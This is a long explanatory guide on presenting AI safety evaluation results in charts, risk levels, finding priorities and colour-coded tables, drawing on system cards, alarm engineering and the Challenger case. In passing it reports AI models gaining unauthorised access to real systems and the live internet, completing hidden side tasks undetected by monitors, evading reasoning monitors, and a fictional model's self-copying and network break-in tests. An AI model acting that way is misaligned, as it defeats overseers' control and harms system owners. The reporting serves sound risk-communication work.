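The EvalEval Coalition argues that companies use the same evaluations as marketing material, release targets and risk assessments, and produce the charts under intense time pressure. This may explain why some charts are published with bars out of proportion to their labels. Companies can easily prevent this mistake by having software draw the bars directly from the table of results and a second person check their heights against the labels.

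### Linear and logarithmic scales

Equal distances represent equal differences on a linear axis but equal ratios on a logarithmic axis, where the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as the distance from 10 to 100.

The Gray Swan results for Claude Opus 4.5 (4.7% success with one attempt, 33.6% with 10 and 63% with 100) look quite different depending on whether the number of attempts is plotted on a logarithmic or a linear axis. On a logarithmic axis, the three results lie almost on a straight line, because each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 29 percentage points. On a linear axis, the line rises steeply and then flattens, because the first increase of 29 percentage points takes 9 extra attempts and the second takes 90. The logarithmic chart suits a reader who worries about attackers with plenty of time and money, while the linear chart is better for deciding how many attempts to allow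 before blocking an account.

A chart in Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 can also be read in two ways. It plots the share of problems the model solved on SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, against the average number of tokens it produced per task at each effort setting. The token axis is logarithmic, as noted in the caption.

A critic could object that this axis hides how sharply token use rises. If four successive settings used 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 tokens, the three steps between them would look equal on the chart, but the last would add 40,000 tokens and the first only 10,000. Anthropic reports that the model does about as well at the maximum setting as at the one below it, so a customer deciding whether to pay for the top settings would want to see how many extra tokens they use.

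The chart's logarithmic axis spreads out the settings that use few tokens, which a linear axis would squeeze together at one end, and makes the gain from each doubling of tokens easy to see. The choice of axis does not change the heights of the points, so Anthropic's main comparison, that Opus 4.8 at minimum effort matches the best result of Opus 4.7, looks the same either way. The logarithmic scale seems reasonable for comparing the two models but poor for judging how many more tokens extra effort uses. Coding scores are not safety results, but testers face the same choice whenever they plot a dangerous skill against the amount of computation they gave the model.

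Logarithmic scales are also useful for failure rates that range from one in a million to one in a hundred, because the lowest rates would be invisible on a linear axis. However, they make a tenfold increase in harm look like a modest step. A logarithmic axis also has no zero, so bars have no natural starting point, and if a test had no failures, its observed rate of zero can't be plotted. Dots work better than bars, and for a test with no failures the drafter can plot the upper limit on its failure rate and label it as a limit.

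### Other models and the threshold

The choice of comparison models can matter as much as the scale. In Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8, a summary table compares the model's capabilities with those of Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus 4.8 has the best score in most rows. The table has no column for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic describes elsewhere in the card as stronger overall. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash beat Opus 4.8 on two of the tests, but its scores appear only in brackets in the Gemini 3.1 Pro column. A designer who turned the four columns into bars could easily leave out the bracketed scores.

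Leaving Mythos Preview out of a chart for customers makes sense, since few of them could use it. But the comparison is important for the release decision, because Anthropic's conclusion about risk relies partly on Opus 4.8 not being more capable than Mythos Preview. The comparison could also reassure readers too much, since a model that is weaker than one restricted to selected partners can still be dangerous when it is available to the general public.

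A threshold line gives readers a reference point that doesn't depend on which other models the drafter picked. Tern's score of 61% on the virus questions looks like a large increase beside a predecessor's 48% but unremarkable beside a rival's 66%. Readers can see that the release should wait only if the chart also has a line at the agreed threshold of 55%.

The axis must also be long enough to include the threshold, even when every score is far below it. A chart of Tern's self-copying tests would show a point at 0 and a line at 4 successes. A thin line can make the threshold seem more exact than the test is, so the score also needs an error bar.

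### The Challenger launch decision

The best-known dispute about whether a better chart could have changed a decision concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost with its crew of seven on 28 January 1986. Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's booster rockets in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. The evening before the launch, forecasters expected temperatures of 26 to 29°F (about −3 to −2°C). Thiokol's engineers recommended against flying below 53°F (12°C), the calculated temperature of the rings on a flight a year earlier, when hot gas had leaked past some of them. Their managers passed this recommendation to NASA. When NASA asked them to reconsider, the managers approved the launch over the engineers' objections.

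Edward Tufte, a writer on data graphics, blamed the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger on the engineers' 13 charts. None of them plotted damage to the booster rockets' O-ring seals against temperature for all the earlier flights. The charts left out the flights without damage, which a reader would need to judge whether cold made damage more likely. Tufte drew the missing scatterplot, which showed damage increasing as the temperature fell, and argued that nobody would have risked the launch after seeing it. LibreTexts' *Data Visualization*, a statistics textbook, still presents Tufte's argument to students.

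Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, responded to Tufte in a 2002 article written with the ethicist Wade Robison and two others. They pointed out that the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's chart because they had O-ring temperatures for only two of the earlier flights. Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures four months before the disaster but received none.

Robison, Boisjoly and their colleagues also objected to both of Tufte's axes. The horizontal axis mixed air temperatures with ring temperatures, though on the flight a year earlier the air was 64°F and the rings were 53°F. The vertical axis combined several kinds of damage into one score, although the engineers' main fear was that a cold ring might not seal at all. According to the reply, Tufte had also misread the engineers' argument. They were warning that the launch would be far colder than any flight they had experience of,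 not claiming to have proved a trend.

Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, and the article concedes that the engineers could have presented their case better. But the missing temperatures seem to refute the claim that they failed to draw an obvious chart. Tufte's general advice to plot both failures and successes against a suspected cause is still good.

The sequence of events also suggests that the charts were not the main obstacle. Thiokol's managers had accepted the recommendation before NASA questioned it. As Robison, Boisjoly and their colleagues tell it, the engineers then had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when normally they would have had to show it was safe. Participants disagree about whether the burden of proof shifted. If it did, a clearer chart might have helped the engineers make their case, but it could not have supplied the missing data or given them the power to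 stop the launch. AI testers are in a similar position if executives treat a lack of proven danger as permission to release a system.

A chart can show where evidence is missing. Before the Challenger launch, engineers could have used the data they had to draw a temperature axis down to the forecast 29°F, with no flights plotted below 53°F. Similarly, if AI testers made at most 200 attempts at each scenario but expect real attackers to make 10,000, the chart's axis for attempts should run to 10,000, with the untested range marked and left empty.

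### Choosing a scale from the question

The drafter can begin by writing down the question that the chart has to answer, ideally before the results arrive. The question usually settles most of the design:

| Question | Scale | Example for Tern |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model crossed the limit? | Linear, from zero to beyond the limit, with the limit drawn | 61% on virus questions, with a line at 55% |
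| How many times as often does it fail? | Linear, from zero, plotting failures | Bars at 1% and 2% |
| How many points did a score move? | Dots on a range wide enough to show the smallest change that matters | Scores of 75% and 78% on an axis from 70% to 85% |
| What does an attacker gain from ten times as many attempts? | Logarithmic for attempts, linear for success | Success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts |
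| Do the tests cover the conditions of real use? | Extended to those conditions, with gaps left empty | Tests up to 200 attempts on an axis to 10,000 |

The third question is the hardest, because the range determines how large a change looks. Correll and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged effect sizes most accurately when the axis spanned about 1.5 standard deviations of the data. For a release decision, the agreed limit is probably a better guide. Tern's team would not accept an increase of more than 0.5 percentage points in the failure rate, so a change of that size has to be clearly visible on the chart.

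Next, the drafter makes a second version of the chart with the other plausible scale and shows both to a colleague who hasn't seen the results. If the colleague draws the same conclusion from each, one chart is enough. If not, the report should print both at the same size, each with a heading describing what it shows. For the Gray Swan results, the headings could be "What each extra attempt adds" for the linear chart and "What ten times as many attempts adds" for the logarithmic one.

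Some evidence supports printing a second chart instead of a warning. Wijnker, Smeets and colleagues tested four ways of correcting bar charts with manipulated vertical axes. All four helped, but showing people an accurate version of the chart worked best, and a weaker benefit remained a week later. The corrections came after the charts had misled people, so the experiment doesn't show how well presenting two charts side by side from the start would work.

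A chart's scale should stay the same from one release to the next. If a new result doesn't fit, the drafter can redraw the previous release's chart on the new scale and print it beside the current one. Otherwise, board members who remember the height of last spring's bar may compare it with a bar drawn on a different scale.

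## Ranking findings and assigning risk levels

A good chart shows the decision-maker how bad one result is. Tern, the fictional model, has several bad results, so the developer's chief executive also needs to know which to fix first and how much danger would remain after the fixes. Priorities rank the findings by how bad the consequence is and how soon someone must act. A risk level, such as "low" or "high", is meant to sum up the remaining danger once the drafters have weighed all the evidence.

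### How plants set alarm priorities

When engineers justify an alarm, they record the consequence of doing nothing and the time the operator has to prevent it. They set the alarm's priority from the same two facts, usually with a table in the company's alarm philosophy. The limits in this example are invented:

| Consequence if nobody acts | Over 30 minutes to respond | 10 to 30 minutes | Under 10 minutes |
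|---|---|---|---|
| Lost production | Low | Low | Medium |
| Damaged equipment | Low | Medium | High |
| Injury or death | Medium | High | High |

Suppose that fuel overflowing from a tank could catch fire and kill someone. An alarm that sounds 15 minutes before the overflow gets a high priority. If the team sets the alarm to sound at a lower fuel level, giving the operator 40 minutes, the priority falls to medium, even though an overflow would be just as dangerous.

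The table leaves out likelihood because something has already gone wrong by the time an alarm sounds, and the team assumes that the consequence will follow unless the operator acts. But the harm that a safety test points to may never happen. Heinrich, McAndrew and Pretty (2021), in *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operations Human-Computer Interaction Technologies*, cite likelihood, severity and practicality as criteria for ranking warnings in general. These criteria probably suit test results better.

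Drafters of a release report also need to adapt the time to respond, which they can do by asking whether someone has to act before the release or could fix the problem afterwards. A company can switch off Tern's browsing tool in an afternoon, but it can't take back advice on building a virus once someone has read it.

EEMUA, the British association behind one of the main alarm guides, recommends giving about 5% of alarms a high priority, 15% a medium one and 80% a low one. Operators can attend to the high-priority alarms first only if there are few of them. Heinrich and colleagues describe a Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, where 87% of the alarms had a high priority. In the 11 minutes before an explosion there in 1994, operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, and the priorities could hardly help them choose which to handle first.

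### A check on forty findings

The recommended shares would put 2 of Tern's 40 findings at high, 6 at medium and 32 at low. Suppose the testers each rank their own findings, and their first draft has 11 high, 14 medium and 15 low. Testers have an incentive to inflate rankings because they may be blamed if a finding they ranked low later causes trouble, but they face no penalty for ranking it high.

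The gap between 11 and 2 is a reason to check each of the 11 against the written definition of "high". The head of product could fix eight of them after release by switching off a feature or adding a filter. The other three are Tern's score on the virus questions, its break-ins into the simulated network and the general method of bypassing its safeguards. After the team has also checked the medium findings, the totals are 3, 7 and 30.

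The team shouldn't demote one of those three findings just to get down to two. A very dangerous model might warrant ten high priorities and a harmless one none, so a quota would make the first look safer than it is and the second more dangerous. The team could also meet a quota without improving anything. If it added 20 trivial tests, Tern would have 60 findings, and three would be 5%.

Nobody seems to have tested whether these shares suit AI evaluations. They are a rule of thumb for plants with thousands of alarms, many of them for minor faults, whereas AI evaluators often choose tests because they expect to find danger. A large departure from them is worth investigating, but a difference of one or two findings means very little.

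Priority also doesn't determine where a result appears. Tern's clean result on self-copying gets a low priority because it requires no action, but it stays on the decision page.

### Priorities in a simulated control room

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested alarm prioritisation in a simulated formaldehyde plant. They divided 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, into four groups of 23, and analysed data from 87 of them. Group 1 had no prioritisation, while groups 2 and 3 did. Group 3 also read the operating procedures on screen instead of on paper. Group 4 had the same setup as group 3, plus an AI system that detected the fault early and suggested what to do.

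Everyone dealt with three faults. In the easiest, a tank's automatic pressure control failed. In the medium one, the nitrogen supply failed and the operator had to switch to a backup that started slowly. In the hardest, temperature control failed and set off a flood of alarms, and for 18 minutes the operator had to keep the reactor from overheating.

The researchers estimated each group's chance of success with two statistical models, a Bayesian network and a logistic regression:

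| Fault | Bayesian network: without priorities | With priorities | Logistic regression: without priorities | With priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Medium | 69% | 87% | 79% | 84% |
| Hard | 22% | 52% | 31% | 38% |

Someone who saw only the Bayesian network's figures would conclude that prioritisation more than doubled success on the hardest fault, a gain of 30 points. The logistic regression estimates a gain of 7 points. When Amazu and colleagues compared the groups' error rates directly, only the hardest fault showed a significant difference (p = 0.034). The apparent rise from 69% to 87% on the medium fault is weak evidence of an effect (p = 0.806). The significant result was one of 31 comparisons between these two groups, and one or two of those would probably fall below 0.05 by chance alone.

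Prioritisation therefore probably helped during the alarm flood, though it is uncertain how much, and made little difference when there were few alarms to sort. Under both models, about half the operators or more would still fail on the hardest fault even with prioritisation. It is also unclear whether the extra tools helped on that fault, because the Bayesian network gives groups 3 and 4 lower chances of success (36% and 31%) than group 2, while the logistic regression gives them higher ones (43% and 45%).

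The participants were mostly students with minutes to act, so the experiment is more relevant to AI monitoring teams than to boards. But if priorities help most when people must attend to many signals at once, drafters should put more effort into ranking the findings in a report with 40 findings than in one with four.

### What a risk level leaves out

Even a perfect ranking doesn't show whether the release is safe enough. A risk level is meant to show that in a word or two. It combines how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, how well the safeguards work and how good the evidence is, but a reader can't recover those parts from the level alone.

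Anthropic rated three risks low for different reasons in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. It treated the model as able to help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but believed its safeguards kept this risk low. It rated the risk from automated AI research low because the model was still much less capable than the company's human researchers. Its reasons for the low misalignment rating had more to do with doubts about the evidence. A reliable way around the safeguards would invalidate the weapons rating but hardly change the one for automated research.

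A level can also stay the same while the risk rises. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". Two months later, it judged the overall risk from the much more capable Mythos Preview to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". A board member who tracked only the level, "very low", would have missed the increase.

A risk level also doesn't show how strong the argument behind it is. A reader who sees only "very low" can't tell whether the rating rests on a strong argument or on one like the automated research argument, which METR found inadequate.

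### How a risk matrix can reverse the order

Many organisations assign levels with a risk matrix, a grid that has likelihood along one side, severity along the other and a rating in each cell. Tony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) showed that such a grid can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

The simplest version has two rows and two columns. Score likelihood and severity from 0 to 1, cut both at 0.5, and multiply them to get the size of the risk. A risk above 0.5 on both counts is "high", a risk above 0.5 on one is "medium", and the rest are "low". Now compare two risks:

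0.51 × 0.51 = 0.26 (high)

0.49 × 0.99 = 0.49 (medium)

The risk rated medium is almost twice as large as the one rated high. A decision-maker who worked down from the top of the list would spend money on the smaller risk first.

Cox also found that the matrix does even worse when the most likely harms are the least severe. Suppose that likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75. A harm with a likelihood of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 has a risk of 0.065 and counts as medium. A harm that scores 0.375 on both has a risk of about 0.14 and counts as low. Every medium risk in this example is smaller than every low one, so ranking the harms at random would be more accurate than using the matrix. AI failures may well follow a similar pattern, with rude answers common and catastrophes rare.

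Cox also calculated that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. In most of the other pairs, the two risks either share a rating or could rank in either order.

Defenders of matrices reply that nobody can estimate the likelihood of a new kind of harm to two decimal places, so the difference between 0.49 and 0.51 is meaningless. They add that a twofold error is often small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. Supporters such as the consultant Julian Talbot also argue that a matrix is convenient and gets a team talking about likelihood and consequences. In many companies, the realistic alternative is someone's unexplained opinion rather than a careful calculation. Even Cox recommended using matrices, with caution and with an explanation of the judgements built into them.

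A grid with logarithmic axes, as Levine (2012) recommended, can also limit the size of ranking errors. Each cell covers, say, a tenfold range of likelihood and a tenfold range of loss. If the rating rises one step with each move to the next cell up in likelihood or loss, a risk can be up to ten times as large as one rated a step higher, but never larger than one rated two steps higher. The linear grid has no such limit. On it, a risk of 0.51 × 0.01 is rated medium and a risk of 0.49 × 0.49 is rated low, although the second is about 47 times larger.

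The best of these replies support using the matrix to start a discussion, but they give weaker support for printing only its output. In two online experiments with 2,699 people, Sutherland and colleagues (2022) found that matrices did not always help people understand risks better than plain text did. Duijm (2015) favours plotting each risk as a point on continuous axes, so that a reader can see how close a "medium" risk is to the border with "high".

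### What readers take "unlikely" to mean

Readers also disagree about what the words mean, and so do writers. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on this phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

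The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tried to prevent this by defining its terms. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, "unlikely" one below 33% and "very unlikely" one below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 people sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the words conveyed. Their answers differed widely and often fell outside the official ranges, even when they had the table of definitions in front of them. Budescu and colleagues (2014) repeated the test with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages, and found that people everywhere tended to read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

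This matters for a report like Anthropic's, which calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". If the company means a chance well under 10%, many readers will assume a higher one, and others may assume one in a million.

In both studies, people's interpretations of a probability term came closer to its official meaning when the numerical range appeared beside it. Wintle and colleagues (2019) tested several ways of presenting the numbers with 924 people, using the scale that American intelligence agencies follow. Without numbers, 32% of interpretations matched the scale, compared with 66% when the range followed each term in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". Neither a link to the full table nor a note that appeared when the reader pointed at the term improved interpretations substantially. Drafters who define their levels in an appendix should therefore expect most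 readers to ignore the definitions.

Even with the numbers in the text, about a third of interpretations didn't match. Board members who see the same scale in every report might do better than participants who saw it once, although these experiments didn't test that.

### A higher level for the same models

In the system card for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had assessed Claude Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk. Three weeks later, it raised the level for misalignment to "low" in a Risk Report covering the models it had as of 15 July, although the models had not changed in between.

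Anthropic had, however, learned more about how its models could behave. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that on 30 July the company reported three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems without authorisation. A mistake in the set-up of an outside company's test environment had given them internet access. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test that was meant to give it internet access. In all of these tests, the models were deliberately running without their cybersecurity safeguards.

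In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic said the new level reflected "increased uncertainty" after these disclosures, though it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower level. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the August report, Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the British incident when it published. The company therefore raised the level partly because it lacked information it wanted.

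The headline of Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) gives a simpler account. It isn't exactly wrong, because greater uncertainty can raise a sensible estimate of the risk. Suppose Tern's team thinks there is a 90% chance that its argument for safety is sound, in which case the risk of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, and a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The average is about 1 in 9,200:

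0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.000109

After an unexplained incident, the team puts the chance of a flaw at 30%:

0.7 × 0.00001 + 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.000307

The average is now about 1 in 3,300, nearly three times as high, even though the model hasn't changed. Investigating the incident might bring the estimate back down if it rose because the evidence weakened, whereas the company would need to repair Tern or add safeguards if the model had become more dangerous. Decision-makers can't tell which has happened from a report that gives only the new level.

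The September card also shows how much can change within the new level. One test measures how often a model completes a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. With extended thinking off, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time, against at most 15% for Mythos Preview, even though Mythos 5.1 faced a stronger monitor. With thinking on, it succeeded 13.9% of the time. Anthropic also acknowledged that its alignment evidence was somewhat weaker for Mythos 5.1 than for Mythos 5, because its staff had used the new model less. It judged that neither the test results nor the weaker evidence significantly changed the overall risk, and it kept the level at "low". That may be right, but a board would want to know how far above 22% the success rate could have been before Anthropic changed the level.

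Anyone comparing risk levels over time also has to check that the levels were reported correctly. Anthropic, for example, had to correct a summary in June that listed the risk as "low" instead of the assessment's "very low".

### "Critical" describes ability, not remaining danger

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework instead uses similar words, "High" and "Critical", as thresholds for what a model can do before counting the safeguards around it. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could create unprecedented new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It requires adequate safeguards before release for models with High capability, and during development as well for those with Critical capability.

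A model can therefore be Critical and still go on sale. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Readers who expect a risk level will find this contradictory. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* called Critical a "threat level" and wrote that OpenAI was going ahead despite "unprecedented security risks". The article mentioned the safeguards, but its readers would probably still think "critical" described the danger of the released product.

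OpenAI's history makes the mistake more understandable. The beta version of its framework scored each model's risk before and after safeguards. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its score after safeguards was "medium" or below, and could develop it further only if that score was "high" or below. Someone who learned the terms then could easily take the release of a Critical model as a broken promise. The old scheme also had the advantage of rating the remaining risk separately. From the phrase "sufficiently minimize", readers can tell that a model passed but not how much risk remains.

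Astra's "Critical" rating would be the same if its safeguards were perfect or missing, so it doesn't show how much they reduce the risk. That matters because some of the safeguards have weak points. On OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for hacking, the model refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves other safeguards to catch the rest. One of these is a set of monitors that read the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can sometimes evade such monitors when testers tell it to, and that it is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

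The same risk label can rest on different kinds of evidence. At first OpenAI could say only that it had not ruled out the dangerous ability in Astra, but by September testers had demonstrated it. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. In July, by contrast, OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and biology. That wording covers both a flagship model and a much cheaper one, and doesn't show whether either was above the threshold, or by how much.

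Comparing Anthropic's risk levels directly with OpenAI's is a mistake. Anthropic's "low" is a judgement about the risk that remains after safeguards, while OpenAI's "Critical" is about what the model could do without them, so the two labels could describe equally dangerous products.

### Five lines for every level

Drafters can prevent much of this confusion by printing a few lines with each level. They should give the ability of the model and the remaining risk separate entries. This is an entry for the remaining risk that Tern helps someone break into company networks, with all the figures for the risk invented:

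| Line | Entry for Tern |
|---|---|
| Level | Medium, with safeguards on and release limited to vetted security firms |
| Definition | A chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 that a user causes over $10 million in damage within a year |
| Margin to the next level | Best estimate 1 in 300, or about a third of the way to "high"; a general release would raise it to 1 in 50, which is high |
| Confidence | Low. Tern broke in fully in 3 of 20 attempts, so its true success rate could be 3% to 38%. Four experts gave estimates from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 80 |
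| What would change it | Down to "low" if the repaired safeguards withstand 40 hours of attack; up to "high" if a vetted firm loses control of its account |

The definition of a risk level has to specify what the level measures and over what period, because a chance of 1 in 300 per year is very different from 1 in 300 per conversation. Reporting the margin between a risk and the next level up would have revealed the increase that Anthropic described in April, which stayed within "very low". With the margin reported, readers are also less likely to treat a risk just below the border as comfortably safe.

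A report should state confidence on a separate line from the risk level so that drafters don't have to hide it in the level. Anthropic's choice in August to move up a level when the evidence weakened is cautious and defensible, but a reader who sees the level and the confidence separately can tell that the company is asking for time to investigate. The confidence line should also report disagreement. One of Tern's four experts thinks the risk is 1 in 80, which would be rated high, and a chief executive should know that before approving the release.

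Nobody has enough data to estimate the chance of a catastrophe caused by an AI model, so a figure such as "1 in 300" may look like a measurement when it is an opinion. This is a better reason to print the experts' range and say where it came from than to use words alone, because readers will attach their own numbers to the words anyway. If the experts can't agree even on a rough range, the drafters can define the risk level by what it permits, such as "low means that we would release without further safeguards". OpenAI's thresholds already work this way, since each has a list of required protections.

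Drafters should fill in the last line before the final results arrive, for the same reason they agree on limits for individual tests in advance.

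## Using colour and layout in reports and dashboards

When drafters print a risk level such as "medium" on an amber background, many readers notice the amber before they read the word. Someone leafing through a report may judge the model from the pattern of red, amber and green alone. Designers of industrial control rooms have detailed rules for colour, because an operator who is distracted or misled by it may miss a fault.

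### Grey for normal, strong colour for trouble

Control room screens used to be much more colourful. *Going Gray*, an article about the display standard ISA-101, describes how colour marked equipment states, pipe contents and alarms. The designer or customer usually decided what each colour meant, so meanings could differ even between two sites of the same company. ISA-101 now tends to favour nearly monochrome screens, often in shades of grey.

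Fermilab, an American particle physics laboratory, is adopting the same approach for its accelerators. Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues (2025) call it a "dull screen" in *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System*. Equipment that is working normally appears in grey, and strong colours such as red appear only when something is wrong. Colour draws the eye, so decorative colour distracts from the alarms. As a rule of thumb, the American nuclear regulator (NRC) recommends in NUREG-0700, its guidelines for reviewing control room displays, that designers highlight at most 10% of the information on a screen when conditions are normal.

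Each colour also needs a single meaning. Honeywell's *Why Gray Backgrounds for DCS Operating Displays* (2011) points out that if red marks both critical alarms and pumps that are off, the operator has to inspect every red object to find out which it is. The NRC allows an exception where the context makes the meaning clear, such as using red for both urgent alarms and open valves. But this exception needs care, because according to the NRC's own table of colour meanings, red typically means an open valve to staff who used to work in fossil fuel plants and a closed one to those who served in the Navy.

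Some readers can't tell the colours apart at all. Hill and colleagues cite figures from the National Eye Institute that colour blindness affects about 8% of men and fewer than 1% of women. One of the two main types makes it hard to distinguish red from green, the two colours that matter most in a traffic-light table. On a board with eight men, the chance that at least one is colour-blind is about even:

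1 − 0.92⁸ = 0.49

The NRC recommends a second cue alongside every colour code, which also helps people reading a black-and-white printout. Hill and colleagues suggest an icon or symbol, and Processing Magazine's *Bridging the gap between automation and operator awareness in the process industries* describes ISA-101 displays that use colour and shape together. In a report, the simplest second cue is a phrase such as "over limit".

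Much of this guidance comes from the judgement of experienced designers. Hill and colleagues base most of their colour rules on earlier guidelines, and they still expect to refine their palette through usability tests.

### A redesigned display in a chemical plant

Trade magazines still quote a 2004 simulator study by the ASM Consortium, a group led by the control system maker Honeywell that includes chemical and refining companies, universities and specialist firms. Chemical Processing's *ASM Outperforms Traditional Interface* (2006) reports that 21 operators at a North American ethylene plant took part. Ten used a traditional display with one window per screen, and 11 used a display based on the consortium's research.

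Operators with the traditional display noticed a fault before the first alarm 10% of the time, dealt with it successfully 70% of the time, and took 18.1 minutes on average. For operators with the new display, the figures were 48%, 96% and 10.6 minutes. Chemical Processing called the rise in successes a "26% improvement", while the refining magazine PTQ (2025) put it at "37% over base case". The increase was 26 percentage points, which is 37% of the original 70%.

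Reising (2004), in *Incident Avoidance through Proactive Monitoring*, gives percentages for each of the four simulated faults, which correspond to these counts:

| Fault | Noticed before the alarm: traditional | New display | Solved: traditional | New display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 2 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 11 | 6 of 10 | 11 of 11 |
| Scenario 4 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 11 | 7 of 10 | 11 of 11 |
| Scenario 7 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 11 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 11 |
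| Scenario 8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 11 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 11 |

Almost all of the gain in early detection came from two faults. On scenario 8 the traditional display did slightly better, although a difference of two operators could easily be due to chance.

The researchers did not randomly assign operators to displays. The two groups came from different units of the plant, and each used its usual kind of display on its own unit's simulator. A preliminary test found no average difference in the groups' experience, and Reising considered the traditional displays better than the industry norm, which should have narrowed the gap. Differences between the units could still explain some of the gap.

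The redesign also changed much more than colour. Operators had charts of recent history permanently on screen, several levels of detail side by side, linked windows that opened the relevant detail automatically, and alarms built into the navigation tabs. Colour probably contributed little to early detection, because no alarm colour appeared before the first alarm. The permanent charts seem a likelier cause, but the study can't isolate their effect from that of the other changes.

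Drafters should therefore think at least as carefully about layout as about colour. The NRC advises designers to keep the data for one task on one page, so that users don't have to remember one page while looking at another. On a decision page, this means printing each result beside its limit, the previous model's result and the main caveat.

### What a green cell means

Suppose that a colleague turns some of the results for Tern, the fictional model, into a slide for the board, with green for good and red for bad. Three of the cells are green:

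| Test | Colour | What the team knows |
|---|---|---|
| Copying itself to another server | Green | 0 successes in 12 tasks; the limit is 4 |
| Revealing private data from uploaded files | Green | 9 failures in 1,000 prompts (0.9%); the limit is 1% |
| Unsafe answers in spoken conversation | Green | Nobody ran the test |

Tern was well below the limit on the first test. It was only just below the limit on the second, and with 1,000 prompts the true failure rate could be from 0.4% to 1.7%. The third test had no result. The colleague's spreadsheet turned a cell green whenever the failure rate was under 1%, and it treated the empty cell as zero.

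The board is unlikely to catch this mistake. The NRC rates green as poor at attracting attention, so readers will probably examine the red cells and pass over the green ones.

Traffic lights also hide how far a result is from its limit. If Tern's rate of revealing private data rose ninefold, from 0.1% to 0.9%, the cell would stay green. A further rise to 1.1% would turn it red, although that adds only two failures per thousand prompts.

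Colour boundaries like this may affect decisions. In two randomised experiments with risk matrices, Proto and colleagues (2023) found preliminary evidence that people valued a risk reduction more when it moved the risk into a different colour. The effect was stronger in, or limited to, people who were good with numbers, so a numerate board may be more susceptible to it. Such a board might pay to cut one failure rate from 1.1% to 0.9%, which turns a cell green, before cutting another from 8% to 4%, which leaves the cell's colour unchanged.

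Colour can also affect how people interpret the number printed with it. Schuldt (2013) showed 93 students a candy bar with a calorie label in either green or red. Those who saw the green label judged the bar healthier, even though both labels gave the same number of calories. A table that prints "0.9%" on a green background could mislead executives in the same way, although they may look harder at the figures than students who have little at stake in judging a snack.

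For storage tanks, the NRC recommends against a colour that changes gradually as the tank fills, and suggests separate codes for dangerous and acceptable levels. The colour then shows whether the level is acceptable, and a number can show how far it is from the limit. In Tern's table, the drafters could similarly print passes in plain black text and use colour only for results over the limit. The three cells would become "0 of 12 (limit 4)", "0.9%, could be up to 1.7% (limit 1%)" and "Not tested". Diagonal stripes behind the last one would keep readers from mistaking it for a pass.

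The 10% rule is meant for normal conditions and doesn't suit the decision page, where four of the six results are past their agreed values. Colouring all four would highlight two-thirds of the page, but the drafters shouldn't colour fewer to meet the rule. They can rely more on order and wording to show which is worst. Colour is more useful in the full table of 40 results, where most entries need no attention.

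Readers can mistake company colours for risk colours. In *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Digital Control System*, Hill, Polzin and colleagues (2023) criticised a Fermilab screen that used the same teal for "crate status clear" and for ordinary headings. An AI developer with a green logo can create the same confusion by showing its own model in green and its rivals in grey on every chart. On a chart of successful attacks, the worst result could then appear in green, which readers may take to mean safe.

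The NRC recommends leaving trademarks off a display when users don't need them for the task. Fermilab's 2025 guide is more lenient about local colours. The control screens for one of the laboratory's buildings had a mint green background because the building is mint green inside. Hill and colleagues suggest keeping the mint green, but only in headings. A developer could similarly limit its brand colour to the report's cover and use labels and shades of grey to distinguish the models in its charts.

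### The valve light at Three Mile Island

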